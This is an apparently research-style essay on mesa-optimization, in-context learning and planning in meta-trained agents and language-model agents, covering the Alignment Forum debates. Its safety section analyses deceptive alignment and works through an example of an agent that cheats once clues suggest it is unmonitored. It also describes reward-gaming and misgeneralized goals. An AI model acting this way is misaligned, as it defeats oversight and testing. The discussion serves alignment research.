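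Jenner and colleagues tested the network on puzzles that it solves. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 similar puzzles, which they called *forgotten puzzles*, that the network gets wrong even though some intermediate layer ranks the correct move first. All three tests gave much the same pattern on these puzzles, with somewhat weaker effects, although look-ahead should have failed there if it determined the network's choice. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one link from the third move to the first had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in the same part of the network.

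In most of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was a check or a capture, but the network chose a quiet move. The team suspected that the late layers favor safe play. When they shifted the activations of one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their explanation, though they did not identify the mechanism that overrides the correct move.

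A network can perform look-ahead and still act on a learned preference that conflicts with the result. If researchers found look-ahead in a meta-trained agent, they would still need to show that its result determines what the agent does.

Leela's training also differs from that of the Sokoban agents. Its network learns to match a record of how often the search program visited each possible move in the training games. This is a pure case of amortized optimization, yet the network appears to have learned some look-ahead. Training a network to replace a search evidently doesn't guarantee that it stores only precomputed answers.

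### From a visible board to a hidden task

Sokoban levels vary as much as meta-training tasks do, and the DRC agent has to handle new levels with frozen weights. But the rules never change and the board is always visible, so an ideal player would have complete information about the level from the start and need no memory of earlier moves.

The DRC nevertheless uses its hidden state heavily. During the extra thinking steps, it receives the same board each time and gets no new information about the level, but its hidden state changes and its later moves improve. The hidden state therefore carries an unfinished calculation from step to step. Mikulik and colleagues explained the poor match from Bayesian belief to hidden state in their bandit agents by redundant records of the past. The Sokoban results show that a trained network can also store part of a plan in its hidden state, although they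 are not evidence that the bandit agents do.

The bandit agents had little need to plan or search, because a direct mapping from counts to choices is enough for their task. Sokoban has no such shortcut, since moving one wall can turn the right first push into one that makes the puzzle unsolvable. We therefore expect training to favor run-time search much more in Sokoban than in bandit tasks.

Planning with a belief also differs from planning on a known board. A Sokoban plan can be a fixed series of moves, because the player knows what each move will do. In the earlier bandit example with two pulls left, the best plan starts with lever B, and the second pull depends on whether B pays.

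The Sokoban methods are hard to reuse here because the agent's second pull depends on the result of the first. Before the first pull, lever B is equally likely to pay or fail, so a decoder predicting the second pull can be right only half the time, even if the agent has worked out the whole plan. Researchers would have to decode what the agent would do after each result, then change the agent's internal representation of one of these responses and see whether the first pull changes too.

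### The nearest tests in meta-trained agents

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied the internal calculations of a small transformer that does face hidden tasks. They trained it on navigation problems, including finding a reward at an unknown place in a grid of 25 squares. Each problem used new random codes for the squares, so the network had to work out which code belonged where. It received a record of another agent's exploration, then a current location, and had to give the best action.

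In new grids, the transformer achieved nearly the maximum return even if the reward appeared only once in the record. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. This could come from planning, but every grid had the same shape, so training could have built the effects of each move into the weights, as with the buttons in the two-step task.

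Fang and Rajan therefore examined the network's internal calculations. They concluded that the network does some of the calculation while it reads the record, stores the intermediate results in its memory and retrieves them when it has to choose. In their view, this method fits neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. It is also not clearly either a stored answer or a search at the moment of choice.

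The experiment could not show the network planning to gain information, because a fixed program did all the exploring. The network also learned from examples of optimal actions rather than from reward, so its training did not encourage it to develop a way to choose what to find out.

*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) presents an agent that learns how its current environment works from the history in its input and simulates possible outcomes before it acts. The agent needed far fewer interactions with the environment than existing meta-reinforcement learning methods. The designers supplied the planning procedure, so the result shows that planning can help such an agent but doesn't show that meta-training alone would produce planning.

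Wang and colleagues offer behavioral evidence of planning to gain information. In a five-pull version of the oracle bandit described earlier, their agent learned to pull the oracle lever once and then pull the lever that the oracle identified, as a Bayes-optimal player would. But the right first pull is the same in every episode, so the agent could have learned it as a habit.

A stronger test would combine hidden information with the variety of Sokoban levels. Suppose an agent sees the whole of a new maze and knows that a treasure is equally likely to be at either of two marked places. A signpost shows which. If going to the wrong place first adds 20 steps, guessing wastes 10 steps on average, so visiting the signpost is worthwhile only if the detour adds fewer than 10. The distances change with every maze, so the agent couldn't rely on a fixed opening and would have to work out how many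 steps the information would save. Researchers could look for the routes to the signpost and to both places in the agent's hidden state, as they did in Sokoban. They could then edit the hidden state to make only the represented detour longer, and see whether the agent stops going to the signpost.

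## Does an amortized Bayesian policy count as a mesa-optimizer?

If the Bayesian reading of the bandit agent is completely right, the agent only updates a belief and maps it directly to a choice of lever. It is then not a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, which requires search, but it is one under a looser definition that covers anything that steers towards a result. Some people also apply the term to any learning procedure that training produces. The definition matters because the term suggests that the agent might pursue a goal of its own, and some definitions justify that worry better than others.

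### Where the 2019 definition draws the line

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search through candidates and rank them by an objective represented inside the system. To meet this definition, the bandit agent's network would have to score the levers by comparing them at run time, for example by what each pull would lead to. The agent does give each lever a probability at the end of each step, which is something like a ranking, but ranking outputs is not enough, since an ordinary image classifier also ranks its possible labels without counting as an optimizer.

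The belief update is a less obvious candidate, but we could describe it as a search through hypotheses about the levers, scored by how well they fit the data. The paper's list of things an optimizer might search through (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) contains only things the system might do, although it ends with "or similar". Von Oswald's group took the broader view when they applied the term "mesa-optimizer" to transformers that fit a regression. Even on that view, the bandit agent is a poor example, because it can update its beliefs by adding 1 to a count instead of going through hypotheses.

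Hubinger and colleagues expect simple tasks to produce agents like this. In tic-tac-toe, their example, a few rules are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce an optimizer. Search also matters less to them than their definition suggests. They explain in a footnote that they ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

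### Controllers and learners

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimization" for two things. A *selection* process can evaluate candidates before choosing one, as a chess program does with moves. A *control* process acts directly on the world and corrects itself as it goes, like a thermostat. Demski finds both concepts meaningful and does not want to reserve the word for either, whereas the 2019 definition covers only selection.

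In 2020, Abram Demski applied his distinction between selection and control to trained networks, calling the two cases *mesa-search* and *mesa-control*. The bandit agent is a controller because it cannot undo a pull, so it has to pull a lever, see the result and adjust. Controllers can be much more sophisticated than a thermostat. A rocket's guidance system, for example, may contain an accurate model of the rocket and an explicit target, yet calculate each correction from a formula without comparing trajectories. A system can therefore represent an objective without searching, which meets only one of the two conditions in the 2019 definition.

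Demski noted that controllers sound less worrying than searchers because they do not plan with a model of the world in the same way. But he saw agents that learn within an episode as a strong counterargument, since a system that has learned how to learn may behave in ways nobody anticipated. He therefore considered a further category, the *mesa-learner*, which he wanted to reserve for networks that have acquired a general-purpose learning procedure.

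Demski's example of the difference is a program that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the program can learn that fact in training. If rain makes more rain likely, the program raises its forecast of rain after one wet day, which already looks a little like learning from a single example. If the pattern itself changes from month to month, the program has to infer which pattern currently holds, and it begins to resemble a general learner. In all three cases, it needs only a good model of how weather varies. Demski thought a real distinction lay somewhere along this range, but he did not know which side the reinforcement learning agents fell on.

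Xiong's team tested frozen agents on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, and the agents hardly adapted in the few episodes they had. This suggests that the agents had learned a good model of how familiar tasks vary rather than a general ability to learn. Agents trained on a much wider range of tasks might do better.

The broadest usage of "mesa-optimizer" covers any learned learning procedure. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, an article that proposes such networks as models of the human mind, says the theory behind the Bayesian reading shows that meta-learning can construct "Bayes-optimal learning algorithms". In this vocabulary, the Bayesian policy is a learned learning algorithm, so the two readings of the bandit agent can both be correct.

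| Definition | Requirement | Verdict on a policy that only updates a belief and maps it to an action | Missing evidence about real agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, as in Hubinger and colleagues and Demski's mesa-search | compares candidates by an objective represented inside the system | no | whether the agent scores options at run time and acts on the scores |
| Mesa-control | steers towards a result by reacting to feedback | yes | how far it still steers towards that result in unfamiliar situations |
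| Mesa-learner in Demski's strict sense | has a general-purpose learning procedure | depends on how general the belief update is | whether it keeps improving on tasks unlike those in training, given enough time |
| Any learned learning procedure | improves within an episode while its weights are frozen | yes | none, since the bandit experiments of 2016 showed this |

### The dispute of 2020

These definitions led to a disagreement on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss technical work. Adam Scholl had written a post about an interview with Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, and about a 2018 paper by Botvinick's group. The group suggested that the brain is arranged like their agents, with the dopamine system training a second reinforcement learning algorithm in the prefrontal cortex. They expected such an algorithm to emerge whenever a system has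 memory, learns its weights by reinforcement learning and trains on a series of related tasks.

Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. He said the researchers had not set out to produce a second learning algorithm, so he also took the result as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers.

One reader, Nevan Wichers, replied that the agent might be following a very simple rule. In a task where it chooses between images, it could, 90% of the time, pick whichever image had earned the most in the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Gwern, who wrote *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on optimizers nested inside other optimizers, answered that such a rule is suboptimal. With two levers, it would keep using about 5% of its pulls on the worse one indefinitely. Gwern added that researchers in the field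 usually describe these agents as doing amortized Bayesian inference, with a fairly simple decision rule on top. This answer rules out the crude rule but doesn't support the claim that the agent searches.

Rohin Shah argued that the paper shouldn't change readers' minds under either meaning of "mesa-optimization". If the term means that the weights encode a search algorithm, he wrote, the paper provides almost no evidence of it, because it only reports how a good policy behaves. If it means that a policy learns without gradient descent, any intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning will do that, so another example shouldn't surprise anyone. Shah had no objection to the phrase "learning algorithm", only to readers treating a result that basic theory predicts as important news.

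His reasoning can be put in Bayesian terms. Suppose a reader assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the agent searches and 90% to the hypothesis that it applies a stored mapping. Both kinds of agent would play the bandit well, so seeing the agent play well doesn't change these probabilities. Only an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other could change them.

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Shah on this point. Although he had upvoted the post, he wrote that the result was not new and revealed nothing about the model's internal structure, so it was not really evidence about mesa-optimization.

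Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues call the research of Wang's and Duan's teams the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The paper's wording explains part of the tension, because Hubinger and colleagues report the two teams' claims without confirming that either network meets the paper's definition of a mesa-optimizer. In the related work section, they write that Wang's team "claim to have produced" a network with its own optimization procedure, and they give the team's argument that a network able to solve very varied tasks without retraining must contain an internal learning procedure. They also write that Duan's team "claim" the trained RL² network is itself doing reinforcement learning.

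The paper isn't entirely consistent, however. An earlier footnote cites Duan's team and a study of learned optimizers as showing that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, but by the paper's own standard, the behavior of RL² could not show this. The paper moves from "learning procedure" to "optimization procedure" without showing that the first implies the second.

Scholl mainly replied that people define search too narrowly. He joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", and said that many interesting systems look like piles of thermostats when viewed from the wrong angle. He could not see how the maze agent from Duan's team could find its way so quickly without doing something that deserves to be called search. He also pointed to the two-step task.

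The maze example depends on an ambiguity in the word "search". The agent searches the maze by walking down corridors until it finds the target. Each step reduces its reward and can't be undone, so in Demski's terms this is control. The 2019 definition requires a search inside the network, in which the agent considers a corridor without entering it. An agent can explore a building efficiently by following a fixed rule, such as "take the nearest door I haven't tried", without comparing any routes in advance. The two-step result is also weak evidence, because a single running count can reproduce it.

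Shah accepted that one could define search as broadly as Scholl liked, but pointed out that if every system that learns quickly is searching, then every generally intelligent policy trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition. Mesa-optimizers would then be certain, and no experiment could change that.

Scholl added a note to his post saying that Shah and Hubinger disagreed with it. Demski had cited the post as significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common, but he later decided it was only a small amount of evidence. He was still more worried than before, because thinking through the range from simple models to general learners had convinced him that problems with learned goals would be frequent.

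The discussion also produced a better and more general explanation of why these agents learn within an episode. Making many small changes to the weights is a clumsy way to track a lever's record, whereas the activations can move straight to the right counts. This explanation requires a memory that can hold sufficient statistics, but it doesn't require search. Hubinger had argued that training can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it, so if good play requires adapting during the episode, the agent has to do the adapting. Others replied that even if a training algorithm changed the weights after every step, one would still expect the agent to learn its own way of adapting.

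### Do diverse tasks favor search?

If we can't tell from behavior which kind of agent meta-training produces, perhaps we can predict it from theory. Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse tasks favor mesa-optimizers, and meta-training uses diverse tasks by design.

They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possible policies. Training supplies P bits in total. There are N kinds of task, each of which requires a completely different policy. The network itself supplies x bits while it works on a task, and building a network that can do so costs f(x) of the bits available in training. The rest of the training effort has to be divided among all N tasks, but the network can direct its own x bits entirely at the task in front of it. If training maximizes the total for each task, it chooses

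x* = argmax_x { (P − f(x))/N + x }, with f(x) no greater than P

The paper does not specify f. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 100, the total rises with x as long as 2x/N is less than 1. The best x is therefore N/2, up to a limit of 10, where the training effort runs out.

| Kinds of task, N | Best x | Bits per task from training | Total per task | Total if x were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
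| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The network contributes about 2% of the total with two kinds of task, 40% with ten, and all of it with twenty or more.

The smooth increase depends on the choice of f. Elsewhere, the paper points out that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all, which would make it hard for gradient descent to find. Suppose the network needs 36 bits of training effort before it can supply anything, so that f(x) = 36 + x² whenever x is above zero. With fewer than 12 kinds of task, the best x is zero, and with slightly more than 12 it jumps to just over 6. The model also assumes that the training effort needed to build the optimizer doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

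For meta-trained agents, a more important question is what x consists of. In the earlier example, two equally likely machines have opposite odds of 90% and 10%, so the agent lacks exactly one bit of information about which machine it is facing. After one pull, it can identify the machine with 90% confidence, so the evidence has supplied 0.53 bits and left 0.47 bits of uncertainty. To benefit from that evidence, the agent only has to stay with a lever that paid and switch after a failure. It adapts to the task at run time without comparing any options.

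So x need not be search, but a better belief helps only if the network already has a good response to it. Suppose there are 1,024 tasks that call for unrelated policies, and ten yes-or-no observations are enough to tell the agent which task it has drawn. The observations narrow the belief by ten bits, but the agent still needs 1,024 stored responses, and training has to produce each of them. A search could produce a response that training never stored. The model combines information about the task and calculation about what to do into the single quantity x.

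The bandit player lacks a lot of information but needs few different solutions. For a player who knew the odds, the best policy would be either always left or always right, so N is 2 in the sense the model requires, even though there are infinitely many pairs of odds. The paper acknowledges that its definition of N is vague, because one can divide an environment into tasks at several levels. In Sokoban, the player lacks no information, but almost every level needs its own solution. The model's argument for search applies much better to Sokoban, where researchers have also found the clearest signs of planning.

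The paper also argues that if training favors short descriptions, it might produce a maze-solving search even when it only ever uses one maze, because a list of every turn in a long maze can take more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. But the short general rule is not always a search. For the coins, it is the formula (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Whether a preference for simplicity favors search therefore depends on whether the task has such a convenient formula.

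The paper also argues that memory should favor optimizers, because a network with memory can store intermediate results and continue a calculation at the next step. It argues that pressure to save computing time should disfavor them, because training would then do more of the calculation in advance. A typical bandit agent has memory, but it must choose a lever after a single pass through its layers. The paper's arguments give good reason to expect meta-training to produce adaptation, but they favor search only on tasks where working out a response is hard.

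### Does the policy have a goal?

Hubinger and colleagues note that a trained network does not necessarily have a mesa-objective. A policy that maps beliefs to actions has none, even if it collects nearly as much reward as possible, because it runs no search that could use one.

The agent receives its reward as an input at every step, but it has no represented desire for reward. In the oracle bandit, it uses the oracle lever's payout as information about the task. An ideal player goes to lever 3 after a payout of 0.3 and to lever 9 after a payout of 0.9. The larger payout is worth slightly more in itself, but it doesn't lead to higher rewards later, because the good lever pays the same wherever it is. Training put the tendency to go for the good lever in the agent's mapping from beliefs to actions.

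We can still ask what the agent's behavior appears to aim at. The 2019 paper calls this apparent aim the *behavioral objective* and defines it as the goal that perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers goals from behavior, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The bandit agent's objective, "collect as many payouts as possible", is much more informative because it predicts what the agent does after many different histories.

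Behavior alone doesn't single out one goal, though. In an example from the paper, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards the agent when the lamp is on. An agent whose goal is to have the lamp on and an agent whose goal is to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The delayed reward contains the information that it depends on the lamp, but training selects agents by their behavior, which is the same for both.

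Goals can also be impossible to separate from beliefs. Training maximizes average return, with each task's return weighted by its probability. If we make one task four times as probable relative to the others and count its rewards as worth a quarter as much, the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose two ideal agents face the two machines from before. Agent A considers both machines equally likely and values all payouts equally. Agent B starts with an 80% belief that the left lever is the good one, but values a payout four times as much if the right lever is the good one. Both pull left and get nothing. A now gives the left-good machine a probability of 10%, while B gives it 31%. The right lever is worth 0.82 to A and the left 0.18, compared with about 2.52 and 0.55 to B. Both agents value the right lever 4.6 times as much as the left, so both switch. They also rank whole policies the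 same way, so they agree about when to explore, and nobody could tell them apart from any record of their pulls on these machines.

*The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* discusses this problem for meta-trained agents, noting that different combinations of reward and world model can produce the same behavior, so inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot identify an agent's goal even with infinite data. Training on prediction, unlike training on reward, determines the agent's belief. Before the first pull, A would predict a payout from the left lever with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.74, and if the machines are equally common, only 0.5 minimizes the expected log-loss.

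The essay also considers where a reward-trained agent gets an incentive to model its environment. It attempts a proof that a policy based on beliefs must outperform any alternative, but the proof fails. It then analyzes the training signal for such a policy and finds that the pressure to learn how the environment works is strongest in high-value situations where the choice of action depends heavily on the task, and mostly early in an episode, while beliefs are still changing quickly. The analysis assumes an agent that behaves roughly like a Thompson sampler, so it may not apply to Bayes-optimal agents.

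Looking inside the network gives only limited help in telling whether it resembles A or B. After any history, A's odds and B's odds for the left-good machine differ by the same factor of four. A decoder trained to recover the correct belief could learn to correct for this factor, so it would succeed equally well on both agents. Its success would show that the hidden state contains the evidence, but not how probable the agent considers each task. If training has merged the probabilities and the values into one mapping, as it may in an amortized policy, there may be no fact about which agent the network resembles.

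### What the label changes for safety

The 2019 paper distinguishes *outer alignment*, which means choosing a training objective that captures what the programmers want, from *inner alignment*, which means making a mesa-optimizer's own objective match the training objective. A policy without a mesa-objective has no inner alignment problem in this strict sense, but it can still pose several of the dangers that people associate with that problem.

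Some failures do seem to require search. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot has learned to maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which works well in training. Later, the robot gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again, and does so. To do this deliberately the first time, it must predict that scattering the dust will lead to more sweeping and prefer that outcome. A fixed mapping from beliefs to actions might scatter the dust by accident, but it could not work out that doing so would serve the learned goal.

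The most serious case in the paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well in training only to keep training from changing its objective. Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must understand that training selects it according to some objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Wang's bandit experiments encourage none of these, because neither memory nor reward carries over between episodes.

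RL² comes slightly closer, because it sometimes gives up reward in one episode to earn more in the next. But training scores those episodes together, so the agent has only learned to make this trade-off within the scored period. That gives it no reason to optimize for how training later changes its weights. The paper suggests that longer-term objectives are most likely when actions have permanent consequences across episodes or when good performance requires planning between them.

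Adaptation without search can still produce behavior that looks deceptive. Suppose that half of an agent's training episodes are monitored, and that cheating gains 1 point in an unmonitored episode but loses 10 in a monitored one. The agent sometimes sees clues, each of which is nine times as likely in an unmonitored episode as in a monitored one. After one clue, the probability that the episode is unmonitored is 90%, and cheating would lose 0.1 points on average, so the Bayes-optimal policy is not to cheat. After a second independent clue, the probability is almost 99% and cheating gains about 0.87 points on average, so the policy cheats. If looking for clues sacrifices little reward, the agent will also look for them, because the information raises its expected score.

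An agent needs only a stored mapping from beliefs to actions to cheat when it infers that it is unmonitored. It does exactly what training rewarded, so this is a failure of outer alignment, and the programmers could correct it by penalizing cheating in unmonitored episodes too. A deceptively aligned optimizer would be harder to correct, since it might behave perfectly in every training episode and cheat for the first time afterwards. An observer who watched only the deployed agent might not be able to tell which of the two it was.

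Learning within an episode also makes an agent harder to test. A ten-step safety test shows what the agent does with ten steps of experience. If the agent keeps adapting for a thousand steps, it may acquire abilities that the test didn't measure, even though its weights haven't changed. This matters most when people consider a system safe because it lacks some ability. Exploration adds another risk, because a Bayes-adaptive policy may experiment where mistakes cause serious harm if they are expected to be minor under its prior.

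An agent can also pursue the wrong target competently without any search. One example from the forum debates is a program that learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red in training. It might learn a rule for firing its thrusters based on where the red ground is, and would then steer skillfully to any nearby red patch. The agent that kept following a misleading partner may be a similar case. Shah regretted that the forum treated mesa-optimizers separately from this wider pattern, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended objective does not.

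Hubinger and colleagues see one advantage in a system that is not an optimizer: it might push its objective to less extreme lengths than an optimizer would, so it could be safe to train on an objective that only roughly matches what people want. For an amortized Bayesian policy, this advantage applies mainly in unfamiliar situations, where the policy can't work out new ways to exploit a flawed objective. The advantage is small on the training tasks, because the Bayes-optimal policy uses any loophole that increases expected reward.

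## Does the account carry over to large transformers and language-model agents?

The agents in the bandit experiments were small recurrent networks trained to maximize their return. Most of the larger systems that adapt with frozen weights are transformers, which keep many earlier steps available instead of compressing them into one hidden state. Researchers have also trained some of these transformers on targets other than return. This second difference matters more for the Bayesian interpretation, because the training target determines what kind of learner results.

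### What different training targets favor

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) kept return as the target and scaled up everything else. Its agent, AdA, acts in simulated 3D worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules, such as two objects turning into something else when they come close together. In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, and its memory carried over between attempts. Extra attempts raised its score on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved across attempts about as fast as human players.

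If the training had fully succeeded, AdA would be Bayes-optimal for its task distribution, but nobody can calculate the optimum for tasks this complex. The team instead compared AdA with a copy that had trained further on the test tasks. Even a Bayes-optimal agent would initially score below that copy, because it wouldn't yet know which task it faced. AdA's scores therefore show that it adapts well but don't measure how close it comes to the optimum.

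Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran the algorithm on many tasks and saved its whole training history on each one. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the episodes before it. Because the actions improve over each history, a good predictor has to produce slightly better behavior than it has just seen. With its weights frozen, the transformer learned new tasks by trial and error. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to do so.

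One of the team's experiments distinguishes a copied learner from a Bayes-optimal one. In a bandit with ten levers, the rewards favored odd-numbered levers 95% of the time during training and even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. The transformer had learned to copy UCB, which has no built-in preference for any lever, and it did nearly as well as UCB in the test. RL², trained to maximize return, did well on the training distribution but poorly in the test. A Bayes-optimal agent would also start out expecting odd levers to be better, but it would give some probability to even levers being better, so it should switch once the odd levers gave low rewards. RL²'s prior therefore probably explains only part of its failure.

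The transformer can also learn from far less data than the algorithm it imitates. For some tasks, Laskin and colleagues' source algorithm pooled the experience of 100 simulated players, but each saved history shows only one player. A transformer that imitates such a history improves at the same pace using only one player's experience.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave a transformer a record D of interactions with a task and trained it to name the best action for that task. They call the result a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). It trains on log-loss, so the argument from the coin example applies, and the best possible output is

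M(a | D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) π*_τ(a)

where π*_τ(a) is the probability that an optimal player who knows the task τ would choose action a. Drawing an action from M is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and playing optimally for it, which is posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence on the assumption that the network fits its training distribution exactly, with a small change to the training for tasks that last several steps.

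On five-armed bandits, DPT performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling without being trained to explore. In a dark room with a hidden goal, it solved new tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and reached a higher final return than RL². RL² has the better target in theory, but an agent with a worse target can still perform better if it is easier to train.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of a general method in which a transformer imitates an expert algorithm, and the choice of expert defines the case. The oracle bandit from Kuo's experiments shows how much the target can matter even if training is perfect:

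| Method | Training target | Best possible result | Play in the oracle bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² and AdA | return over all attempts | Bayes-optimal policy | pulls the oracle lever first and earns 25.55 on average |
| Algorithm Distillation | another learner's next action | copy of that learner | pulls the oracle lever only if that learner would |
| DPT | best action for the task | posterior sampling | never pulls the oracle lever and earns 14.4 on average |

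A player who already knew the good lever would not need the oracle, so the oracle lever is never the correct answer in DPT's training. A perfect DPT would therefore try the ordinary levers one by one until it found the good one.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

The two-lever example showed that a network that imitates an expert can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this error a delusion and warns that it can affect any sequence model that acts by predicting the next action in its training records.

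The error can grow with the evidence even if the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert in that example pulls the better lever only 95% of the time, and a model trained on the expert's records pulls left three times and gets nothing each time. Each failure divides the odds that left is better by 9, but the model also multiplies them by 19 for each pull. It therefore assigns a 90% probability to left being the better lever, although the correct probability is 1 in 730, and further failures will raise the probability it assigns.

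*Shaking the foundations* notes that the problem disappears if no hidden fact influences both the actions and the observations in the records. Lee and colleagues' proof makes a similar assumption, that the actions in a record depend only on what the record shows. When they deliberately broke this rule by mixing in expert play, the network learned to be more cautious when given a fixed dataset, much like a method that picks the lever with the highest pessimistic estimate.

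Language models learn to predict text by people who often know more than they write down, so the models may be prone to the same error when they continue their own writing. Reinforcement learning on their own episodes should counteract it.

### Are a language model's predictions Bayesian?

Nobody can write down a language model's prior, so researchers can't compare its predictions with an exact posterior, as Mikulik's team did for coins. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require the prior. It relies on the *martingale property*, which means that a Bayesian's current prediction has to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more observation. This property holds when the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

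After two heads, the Bayesian coin predictor gives the next flip a 0.75 probability of heads. If the flip lands heads, the prediction rises to 0.8, and if it lands tails, it falls to 0.6. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, which equals the current prediction, as required. Suppose a language model also gives heads a 0.75 probability, but its prediction would rise to 0.9 after another head and fall to 0.6 after a tail. The average is then 0.825 instead of 0.75, so the model violates the property, whatever its prior about the coin.

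Falck and colleagues found violations in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The result counts against exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, and it fits the sensitivity to the order of examples that Shen's team found in LLaMa-7B. But a Bayesian who suspected that order mattered could also fail the test, and order does matter in most text. The experiments also test prediction by models from 2024 or earlier, and provide little evidence about newer models trained to act.

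The early evidence from bandit problems was also unfavorable. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models a prompt describing a bandit problem and the results so far, and let the models choose the levers. They found that such agents do not explore robustly without substantial help, according to Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that later bandit studies often found "brittle or inconsistent exploration" in models without targeted training. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports more mixed results, with prompting enough for some problems and an explicit bandit method needed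 for others.

These results don't contradict the theory of meta-training. A model trained to predict text gets no reward for finding things out, so we have no reason to expect it to explore like a Bayes-optimal player.

### Training language models over several attempts

More recent projects train language models on the kind of objective that Duan's team used for RL² in 2016, scoring several attempts at the same task together.

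Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, with up to three attempts per task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and its input for the next attempt contains the reflection and the record of the failure. Training discounts a success on the second attempt to 0.6 and one on the third to 0.36. Jiang and colleagues compared this method, LaMer, with several reinforcement learning methods that treat each attempt separately. The strongest of these, GiGPO, used the same number of attempts in each training step as LaMer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts. In Webshop, the model must find a product in a simulated online shop.

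| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but better overall, as we would expect of an agent that has learned to gather information. The later gains outweigh the early loss under LaMer's training objective, which weights successes on the second and third attempts by 0.6 and 0.36. In MineSweeper, LaMer averages about 0.60 discounted successes per task, and GiGPO averages 0.54.

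To test transfer, Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation and tested them on two others. On tasks that involve cooling an object, LaMer solved 81.0%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks that involve placing two objects, it solved 50.2%, compared with 36.0%. The new chores took place in the same simulated household as the training chores. The team claims generalization only to harder versions of the training environments and to fairly similar environments.

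Lin and colleagues tested transfer to different games. Their method, ORBIT, trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three episodes per task and one point for each success. They then tested it on mazes, where it sees only its immediate surroundings, and on Mastermind, where it has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. The baseline trained on the same five games but scored each episode separately. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the success rates in the third episode were:

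| Test game | No extra training | Episodes scored separately | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Adaptation therefore extends to environments outside the training set, unlike in the frozen agents that Xiong's team tested. A language model has an advantage here because it has already learned a great deal about mazes and guessing games from text. Mastermind is also only partly new, since the player must find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, as in Wordle. ORBIT's lead over the baseline was 0.38 in Mastermind but only 0.10 in the maze, which resembles the training games less.

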